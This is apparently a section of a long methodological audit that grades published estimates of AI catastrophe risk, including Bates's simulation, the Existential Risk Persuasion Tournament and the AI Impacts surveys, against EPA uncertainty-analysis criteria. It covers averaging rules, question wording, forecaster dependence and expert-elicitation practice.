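A simulation is numerically stable if running it again, or with more draws, gives nearly the same answer. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* contains several checks, but none tests numerical stability. In one, Bates replaced the survey responses with copies of Carlsmith's estimates, altered by at most 1 percent, and got Carlsmith's answer. That suggests his spreadsheet works as intended. He also ran the simulation with only the self-described experts' responses and with the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, which tests sensitivity to the inputs.

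Readers can work out part of the missing check themselves. The standard error of a mean, which measures how much it typically varies between runs, is s/√n for n draws with standard deviation s. For numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, s can be no larger than √(m(1 − m)). With m = 0.097 and n = 5,000, the standard error is at most

0.30/√5,000 = 0.0042,

or 0.4 percentage points. The simulated mean is within 0.1 points of the exact 9.7 percent. The upper tail is also fairly steady. About 5 percent of the products show a risk of at least 50 percent, and that share has a standard error of 0.3 points.

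The claim that the risk is probably below 3 percent is less secure. In Bates's rounded figures, about 51 percent of the products are below 3 percent, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so another run could easily put the share just under half. The 1.6 percent headline figure is also numerically unreliable, because Bates's computer could not calculate the 5,000th root and he used an unspecified approximation. A commenter gave him the standard solution, which is to average the logarithms and convert back.

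More draws would remove this random error with little extra computing, but they can't correct a mistake in the inputs. The simulation would converge just as well if all 42 sets of answers were replaced with random numbers. When a reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end, Bates found that the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. A million draws would make either figure precise, but wouldn't show whether the dropped answers came from careless respondents or unusually perceptive ones.

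### Grades under Conditions 5, 6 and 7

| Item | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 5** | | |
| Bates: output distribution | Met | |
| Bates: full input distributions | Recoverable | The anonymised survey answers |
| Bates: separating variability from uncertainty | Needs new work | A survey that asks each respondent for a range |
| Analytica model: input and output distributions | Met | |
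| Analytica model: reasons for the outside-view weights | Needs new work | Evidence on how well each kind of argument has performed |
| **Condition 6** | | |
| Bates: stability of the centre and upper tail | Needs new work | Repeated runs with more draws |
| Analytica model: stability of the centre and upper tail | Needs new work | Repeated runs, with the size of the variation between them |
| Meyer: stability of the extracted model | Needs new work | Repeated extractions from the same text |
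| **Condition 7** | | |
| Bates: single-value calculation | Met | |
| Bates: explanation of the gap between 18.7 and 1.6 percent | Recoverable | An account based on the other averages he has already calculated |
| Bates's race model: comparison with the version without a race | Met | |
| Analytica model: single-value calculation and explanation | Met | |

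## Auditing forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Each participant in a tournament or survey gives a probability for the final outcome, without having to break the risk into premises, and the organisers combine the answers into one aggregate. An auditor can treat the individual answers as the inputs and the averaging rule as the model, which makes the EPA's questions fairly easy to apply.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

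The largest exercise of this kind ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people, counting 80 as superforecasters and 89 as experts. The participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and stopped updating on October 31. Rose Hadshar and FRI describe the AI results in a joint post.

FRI could not reward forecasters for accuracy about human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the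 highest scores. FRI also gave prizes for good written reasons.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Someone who believed the risk was 20 percent, but expected most people to say 1 percent, could enter the first number as their own forecast and the second as their prediction of the others, and still score well. The method gives people a reason to think hard about the question, but it doesn't directly reward them for giving an accurate probability of their own.

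FRI asked about two AI outcomes. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. The medians were as follows:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
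| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These endpoints satisfy Condition 1 better than Carlsmith's do, because somebody could in principle count a population of 5,000, and identifying either outcome doesn't require a theory of what makes the future valuable. But the forecasts depend on what people do about the risk, and FRI did not specify a level of safety work. Some teams expected regulation to reduce the danger and others expected it to fail, so the median combines different assumptions about countermeasures.

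Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither of the two groups materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### What an outsider can reproduce

Reproducing a tournament's results under Condition 2 could mean recomputing the aggregate forecast, following the reasons behind it, or repeating the tournament with new participants.

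Outsiders can recompute the aggregate. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 individual forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 and shared his spreadsheet. He pooled all the participants, including experts on other subjects, and converted each forecast to an annual risk over 78 years. His median is 0.0129 percent a year, not counting forecasts of exactly zero. Converted back, this gives

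1 − (1 − 0.000129)^78 = 0.010,

or 1.0 percent by 2100, which lies between the medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

FRI has also put its analysis code online. According to FRI's *xpt-lib*, the repository contains all the R code behind the tournament report and a file with the full question texts and resolution criteria. The documentation has small flaws. The installation instructions still refer to a private repository, and Hadshar's text gives 80 superforecasters where her table has 88.

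The reasons are harder to connect to the numbers. Each team summarised the arguments its members made, and Hadshar sorts these arguments and quotes from them. Sceptics doubted, for example, that an AI would bother to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI systems might need to succeed only once. A reader learns what people argued about, but not why the median AI expert chose 3 percent rather than 1 or 10. Nobody has to defend a median the way Carlsmith had to defend each of his own numbers.

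Another organisation could put the same questions to new forecasters, but they would know about several years of AI progress since October 2022, so different answers would not show that FRI had made a mistake. An assessor who retests a polluted site after a flood has the same problem. The published forecasts and code are enough for the EPA's test.

### How the averaging rule changes the answer

An aggregate has no premises, so in the sensitivity analysis for Condition 3 an analyst can instead vary the averaging rule, the group of forecasters, the question wording and the answer format.

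Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent. The table shows three averages of their answers and how each responds to a change.

| Case | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts as given | 1% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| The lowest forecaster says one in a billion | 1% | 11.2% | 0.09% |
| The highest forecaster says 90% | 1% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
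| Two more people join and say 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| The form accepts nothing below 1% | 1% | 11.6% | 3.4% |

The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer forecasts are, but it can fall tenfold when two people join the group. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, drops tenfold when the lowest forecaster gives an even smaller number.

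Real forecasts differ as much as the invented ones. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the same population threshold and deadline as the tournament. Its 44 forecasters gave a median of 1.0 percent and a mean of 19.1 percent. If both figures weight forecasters equally, the more worried half must have averaged at least 37 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report the forecasters' estimate of the risk as either 1 percent or 19 percent.

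In Grilo's analysis of the tournament, the mean annual risk of extinction from AI is 0.120 percent, 22 times the 0.00548 percent given by the geometric mean of odds. The individual forecasts differ far more, from about one chance in a million by 2100 at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. Grilo concludes that a forecaster's optimism or pessimism matters much more than the choice of average.

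Seven forecasters, six of them superforecasters, said the risk was exactly zero. Grilo left them out because he thinks nobody can be infinitely confident, although he suspects they meant the risk was astronomically low. Including one zero would make the geometric mean zero. Bates's rule of changing zeros to 1 percent would move these seven people, the most sceptical in the tournament, to the pooled median. If each had given the smallest non-zero forecast in the data, about one in a hundred billion, the geometric mean for the whole period would fall from roughly 0.4 to 0.2 percent, while the arithmetic mean would fall by only about 4 percent of its value.

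Hadshar presents medians and refers readers to FRI's published reasons for preferring them. The median reasonably summarizes the typical participant's view, but someone who gives every forecaster's view equal weight needs the mean to calculate expected harm.

### Which forecasters count, and how independent they are

Using AI experts' forecasts instead of superforecasters' raises the estimate of extinction by 2100 about eightfold, from 0.38 to 3 percent. Past accuracy doesn't show which group to prefer, since FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that they did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

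One could also use only the forecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring. In the top fifth, the 16 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the five AI experts gave 0.24 percent. This restriction cuts the experts' median by a factor of more than twelve, but the new median is the middle answer of only five people.

Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well in this way also tend to make better short-range forecasts, which is some reason to trust them. But the superforecasters' advantage came from being better at predicting other superforecasters. They and the experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's views.

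The same social ties are the equivalent of the dependencies in Condition 4. Eighty-eight answers provide less evidence than their number suggests if the people who gave them read the same essays and discuss them together. Suppose that every forecaster's error has the same variance and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

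independent forecasts. With n = 88 and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about nine. Adding more forecasters of the same kind helps very little after that, since the figure can never exceed ten. FRI discusses the social explanation, but an estimate of the effect would require someone to guess how far the forecasters share the same mistakes.

### How wording affected the AI Impacts surveys

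AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there have been four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and other works report that the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Participants in that round received one of three questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wordings, which all concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

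| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | At least 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the first median, along with a mean of 16.2 percent. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* also gives 5 percent for the 100-year version, but describes both figures as means. The remaining median follows from a sentence that IFLScience quotes from the researchers, which says that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance above 10 percent. If the median answer to a question is 5 percent, most answers can't be above 10 percent, so the 51.4 percent must belong to the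 question about control.

The second question covers only extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while the first also covers extinction that AI causes in other ways, such as through a deliberate attack. A consistent person would therefore give the second question the same probability as the first or a lower one, but the respondents gave it a higher one. The three medians together do not form a coherent set of beliefs, although no respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

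Limiting the question to 100 years left the median at 5 percent, which is just as puzzling. Either most researchers think any such disaster would happen within a century, or they pick a round number to express moderate concern and pay little attention to the date.

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The response rate was about 10 percent, and 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The median answer to the general question had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean was 18.3 percent, only about two points above the 2023 figure.

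The doubled median probably overstates the change in opinion. Survey respondents favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a modest share of people move from one to the other. With all three wordings pooled, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent. If around 15 of them, about 1 percent of all respondents, had answered below 10 percent, the pooled median would have fallen below 10 percent too. This sensitivity is relevant to Condition 6, in which the EPA asks whether the centre of a result is numerically stable.

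Wording also affects when researchers expect advanced AI, as in the survey that Carlsmith cited for premise 1. In the 2024 round, they gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why the two dates are 56 years apart. In 2023 the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Anyone who bases a risk estimate on one of these dates should at least recalculate it with the other.

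The wording also changes, less obviously, in FRI's own sensitivity test. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1 percent. The same people had given 0.225 percent for AI extinction in the tournament, so Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate.

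The tournament question, however, names AI as the cause, while the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, asks for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1 percent. If they took the follow-up literally, their answer may reflect no extra danger from AGI. The surrounding questions may have made it clear that FRI meant extinction caused by AI, but the fourfold increase is reliable only if they did.

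### The form in which people answer

In the example with five forecasters, a form that accepted nothing below 1 percent raised the geometric mean of odds almost fourfold, although nobody had changed their mind. An organiser could measure this effect in real people by randomly giving similar forecasters different forms, such as one that asks for percentages and one that asks for odds like "1 in 10,000".

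Comparing surveys without random assignment reveals little about the effect of answer format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, adapting the first AI Impacts question but offering ranges instead of a blank space. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent, while the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5 percent. The format can explain only part of this difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the question had an added remark about "unimpeded" development, and more than two years had passed. The ranges also hide whether the median respondent in the audience meant 41 or 59 percent.

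Organisers can also misreport what a survey question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly answer questions about AI. In one question, members predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23 percent, which FRI originally reported as an ordinary probability. FRI corrected the wording after criticism, according to a commenter under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can be very different. Someone who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23, even if they think the scenario is impossible.

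### What would change the forecasters' minds

FRI followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 participants in April and May 2023. Half were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

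The sceptics' median probability for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10 percent at the start and 0.12 percent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of the changes had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Their estimates therefore included assumptions about human countermeasures, which readers could not have seen from the percentages alone.

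The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. This is a form of sensitivity analysis suited to an estimate without equations. In one of the report's illustrations, a worried person starts at 25 percent and names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

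0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.0,

so the forecasts are consistent. A good crux produces large changes in both directions and isn't almost certain to turn out one way.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models have dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments and cared more about progress in alignment research. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030, which is another reason not to count forecasters as independent sources of evidence.

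The two groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. That is a third higher, compared with 167 times as high for existential catastrophe by 2100. This question covered both a longer period and a broader range of outcomes, so the medians don't show how much each change contributed to the narrower gap. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human performance on nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed more about what would happen next, and how soon. The worried group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

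### Recent panels with broader outcomes

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith notes for comparison that Hurricane Katrina cost about $170 billion. The experts could therefore expect several such catastrophes and still think human extinction very unlikely.

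The study handles one part of Condition 1 better than the tournament did, because it shows how much difference the experts expect human countermeasures to make. The experts answered once assuming business as usual and again assuming that people adopt pragmatic safeguards. Even with safeguards, they gave five risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, including dangerous AI capabilities and the concentration of power.

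Other panels ask about a particular harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is about a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a forecast can help a government prepare, but it can't serve as an estimate of existential catastrophe.

### Comparing extinction by 2100 with existential catastrophe by 2070

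For AI estimates, Condition 8 requires figures to share an endpoint before anyone compares them. The main ones do not:

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| FRI's tournament | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% or 3% |
| AI Impacts (2024 round, general question) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
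| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or a million years with under a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion | 2100 (collapse must begin by then) | 0.12% or 20% |

Neither Carlsmith's endpoint nor the tournament's contains the other, so a later deadline or a higher threshold doesn't by itself show which probability should be larger. If AI systems took permanent control in 2065 but kept billions of people alive and comfortable, Carlsmith would very probably count this as an existential catastrophe. The tournament's forecasters would not count it as extinction, and it would not meet the adversarial collaboration's definition either, though Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "existential catastrophe". If terrorists used an obedient AI to design a plague that left 3,000 survivors, the tournament's outcome would plausibly cover it, but Carlsmith would exclude it because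 the AI didn't seek power.

Hadshar's comparison table nevertheless lists Carlsmith's 5 percent under extinction, alongside the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. It also lists the product of his first four premises, about 14 percent, under catastrophic risk. That product is the chance of roughly a trillion dollars of damage, whereas the tournament defines catastrophe as the deaths of about 800 million people. Hadshar warns in footnotes that dates and definitions may differ, but a reader who looks only at the table will see a thirteenfold disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

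A rough adjustment shows how unreliable that ratio is. The tournament has no forecast for 2070, but the superforecasters' median for that year must lie between their 0.03 percent for 2050 and their 0.38 percent for 2100. A straight line between the two gives 0.17 percent, and the same method gives 1.9 percent for the AI experts. Carlsmith doesn't say how many of the catastrophes in his estimate would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2070, so the next table shows three possibilities.

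| Share of Carlsmith's catastrophes that are extinctions by 2070 | His implied risk of extinction by 2070 | Compared with superforecasters | Compared with AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1% | 30 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| 50% | 2.6% | 15 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3 times as high | About a quarter |

Matching the dates widens the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, while matching the outcomes narrows it. He may be more or less worried than the AI experts, depending on the share. This table doesn't adjust for the difference in causes, which would require subtracting misuse and other routes to extinction from the tournament's forecasts.

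Even the ranking of dangers can depend on the endpoint. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38 percent versus 0.074 percent).

The best solution is to ask the same forecasters about both endpoints. Good Judgment's superforecasters, who worked through Carlsmith's premises, gave an overall probability of 1 percent for existential catastrophe by 2070. Despite the earlier deadline, that is higher than the tournament's 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100, as one might expect because existential catastrophe is the broader outcome. But the estimates came from separate exercises, so different opinions about AI could also explain the gap.

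### Grades for the tournament and the surveys

| Item | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | | |
| Tournament: outcome and deadline | Met | |
| Tournament: assumed human countermeasures | Needs new work | Forecasts under stated levels of safety effort |
| AI Impacts, general question: outcome and deadline | Needs new work | A date, and a test for disempowerment as severe as extinction |
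| Adversarial collaboration: outcome and deadline | Met | |
| **Condition 2** | | |
| Tournament: recomputing the aggregate | Met | |
| Tournament: reasons behind individual forecasts | Recoverable | Full written reasons, each linked to a forecast |
| **Condition 3** | | |
| Tournament: effect of the group and the averaging rule | Met | |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round: effect of the wording | Met | |
| Tournament: effect of the response form | Needs new work | Random assignment of similar forecasters to different forms |
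| Adversarial collaboration: evidence that would change the forecasts | Met | |
| **Condition 4** | | |
| Tournament: effect of dependence between forecasters | Needs new work | Results under several assumed levels of shared error |
| **Condition 5** | | |
| Tournament: distribution of the forecasts | Met | |
| Tournament: separating variability from uncertainty | Needs new work | A range from each forecaster as well as a single probability |
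| **Condition 8** | | |
| Tournament and Carlsmith: warning about different endpoints | Met | |
| Tournament and Carlsmith: conversion between endpoints | Needs new work | Answers on both endpoints from the same people |

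## Checking who the experts were and what was disclosed about them

Carlsmith's premises, the survey answers in Bates's simulation and the tournament forecasts are personal judgments, so their worth depends partly on who made them. The EPA covers this in Principle 6, one of the four principles behind Condition 2.

The EPA lets analysts turn expert opinions into distributions for the simulation, or use them to pick a few plausible scenarios and analyse each one separately. Either way, analysts should be "very explicit" that they are relying on expert judgment. Distributions based on opinion may be biased, and readers who don't know their source may mistake them for measurements. If such a distribution noticeably affects the result, the analyst has to highlight this when describing the uncertainty.

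Carlsmith, Bates and the organisers of the tournament and surveys all present their numbers openly as opinions, so they meet that much of Principle 6. It is harder to say whether the opinions come from experts. The EPA takes its definition from a 1996 report by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, under which an expert:

1. has training and experience that give superior knowledge of the subject;
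2. has access to relevant information;
3. can process that information and use it effectively;
4. has recognition, from peers or from the people running the study, as someone qualified to judge the assumptions, models and parameters in the detail required.

An AI researcher with a long publication record satisfies the first part but may never have had to put a probability on anything. A superforecaster has a good record on the third part but usually has no special training in AI. The fourth part is easy to satisfy because whoever runs the study can provide the recognition.

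*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper on public policy, distinguishes topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which none do. AI catastrophe probably includes both kinds. Some people know a great deal about how developers train AI systems and how fast the systems have improved, which helps with Carlsmith's premise 1. But nobody has seen a society try to regain control from AI systems, which is the subject of premise 5.

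### What good practice looks like

EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) gives much more detail. Expert elicitation is a planned and documented process for getting experts to state their judgments about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. The task force says its paper is not official EPA policy, so an author who ignores it may still satisfy Principle 6.

The elicitations it describes are small and slow. In an informal survey of 38 studies, almost 90 percent used 11 experts or fewer, and the largest used 24. The organisers send each expert papers that represent all the serious points of view. They may also hold a workshop to train the experts in probability and warn them about common biases. An analyst then interviews each expert in private and later asks them to confirm the recorded answers.

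For this audit, the task force's advice can be reduced to five checks:

| Check | What the task force recommends |
|---|---|
| Selection | State the criteria and who applied them, and cover the range of credible views |
| Identity | List the experts with their affiliations and fields, and anyone who declined |
| Interests | Choose people without financial conflicts or an appearance of partiality, and report any concerns |
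| Reasons | Record the thinking behind the judgments, especially the outlying ones |
| Skill | Where possible, test the experts on questions with known answers |

The task force also says that organisers should ask only about technical quantities that are measurable, at least in principle, and not about societal values. That excludes premise 6, the value judgement on which Carlsmith was also reluctant to defer to forecasters.

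### How the organisers found their participants

Carlsmith's estimate comes from one person, whereas a typical elicitation uses at least three experts. The task force also separates the expert from the analyst who designs the questions and conducts the interview. Carlsmith did both jobs, so no separate analyst asked him why he gave premise 3 a probability of 40 percent rather than 25 percent.

The twelve published reviews of Carlsmith's report are closer to what the task force had in mind. Each reviewer answered separately and explained their answers, and ten of the twelve gave their names. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, chose the reviewers. Practitioners disagree about whether a sponsor should pick the panel. Doing so lets the sponsor control the panel's quality, but a third party will look more objective.

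Bates's panel has a weaker claim to expertise. Of his 42 respondents, 14 were classed as experts based only on their own description. The EPA's definition requires recognition by peers or by the organiser. Bates could have asked for publications or work history and applied a stated rule to decide who qualified.

Published accounts differ on how many experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI's full tournament report lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* also gives 89 superforecasters, whom FRI recruited with the company Good Judgment. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and the text of Hadshar's post instead give 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The full report is more reliable because its breakdown of the experts adds up to 80, with 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks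 in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. Its count also fits Hadshar's table, in which 88 superforecasters gave forecasts about AI. The AI experts' median of 3 percent for extinction by 2100 comes from 29 of the 32.

To find experts, FRI contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts categorised them by publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, included some initial questions about applicants' views on existential risk.

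Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long given priority to AI risk. About 42 percent of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44 percent of the experts and 11 percent of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk. The experts may have given higher estimates because they had studied the subject, or they may have taken up the subject because they were already worried.

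An invented example shows how much recruitment could matter. Suppose that experts who attend the meetups put the risk at 10 percent on average and other experts put it at 1 percent. With 42 percent attendees, the mean is

0.42 × 10 + 0.58 × 1 = 4.8 percent.

If attendees made up only 10 percent of the panel, the mean would be 1.9 percent, although nobody's opinion would have changed.

The AI Impacts surveys provide a partial check, because they go to published AI researchers regardless of their views on risk. In 2023, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. That is higher than the 3 percent from the tournament's AI experts, though it covers a broader outcome. The comparison provides no evidence that FRI recruited unusually worried AI experts.

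The surveys also have a selection problem. In the 2024 round, only about 10 percent of the researchers responded, and about 51 percent of those who answered the extinction questions put the risk at 10 percent or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to about 95 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's large sample doesn't narrow that range.

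### What the participants had at stake

The task force wants experts with neither a conflict of interest, which is financial, nor an appearance of partiality, which need not involve money. Few panels on AI risk could meet this standard, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that sell it, and many who have thought hardest about catastrophe work for organisations whose donors regard it as a serious danger. Disclosure is a more realistic requirement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance the task force quotes, looks for experts willing to declare potential conflicts on the record.

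Carlsmith handles disclosure well. He names his employer and says he and the people he talks to come from circles that select heavily for concern about AI. Readers can't calculate a correction from that, but they know which way it would go. Bates entered his essay in a contest whose sponsor had said a much lower figure would change its direction, so he had something to gain from finding one. The contest was public, but his respondents' interests are unknown.

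The tournament's organisers have said that confidentiality prevents them from disclosing participants' institutions and roles. The experts included AI researchers from leading industrial labs, but readers can't tell how many of the 32 AI experts worked at one. FRI's analysts have already examined the work histories, so it could publish the number of experts from each type of employer without identifying anyone.

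### Recording reasons and checking the numbers

Carlsmith and his reviewers published their arguments alongside their numbers, whereas the tournament's published arguments are those of whole teams.

Publishing the reasons behind forecasts can also be dangerous. FRI left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them and writing down reasons might generate hazardous information. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without explanations. The same concern could justify withholding some reasoning about AI, such as a detailed account of how a system might attack infrastructure.

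The task force's last step, in which experts confirm their answers, would have cleared up several puzzles in the AI estimates. Grilo had to guess what seven forecasters meant by a risk of exactly zero, and Bates changed answers of zero to 1 percent. An interviewer would have asked the forecasters what they meant. An interviewer could also have shown Carlsmith's reviewer Garfinkel the surprisingly low product of the probabilities he gave the premises, and let him revise whichever number he no longer believed.

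Eliciting and reporting very small probabilities also requires better tools. One popular interview aid is a wheel with a coloured wedge. The expert adjusts the wedge until a spinner seems as likely to stop on it as the event is to happen. For the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, the wedge would be 1.4 degrees wide, too narrow to judge by eye. The task force passes on advice to report results as frequencies with a constant denominator. The tournament's two medians would then be 38 and 300 in 10,000.

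### When to combine the answers

The task force is wary of averaging experts' estimates. Averaging may be appropriate when the experts differ from one another by less than each one's own uncertainty, but if they differ by more, they may be reasoning in incompatible ways. For example, an epidemiologist may trust studies of human populations and doubt animal experiments, while a toxicologist does the opposite. An average of their answers may not correspond to any coherent view of the evidence.

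FRI's adversarial collaboration looks like such a case, because the sceptics and the worried experts trusted different kinds of evidence. The midpoint of their final medians is about 10 percent, which is half the worried group's median and more than 80 times the sceptics'. FRI was therefore right to report the groups separately.

The task force also cites David Keith's warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. The share depends on whom the organisers invited. If FRI had recruited twice as many superforecasters, the tournament's pooled median would probably have been lower, even though the actual risk would have been the same.

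### How accurate the tournament's forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
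| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But a single mistake about the speed of progress would affect all four answers. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

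Even that may be too generous to the experts, because the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their better results on AI, where change was fast, may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

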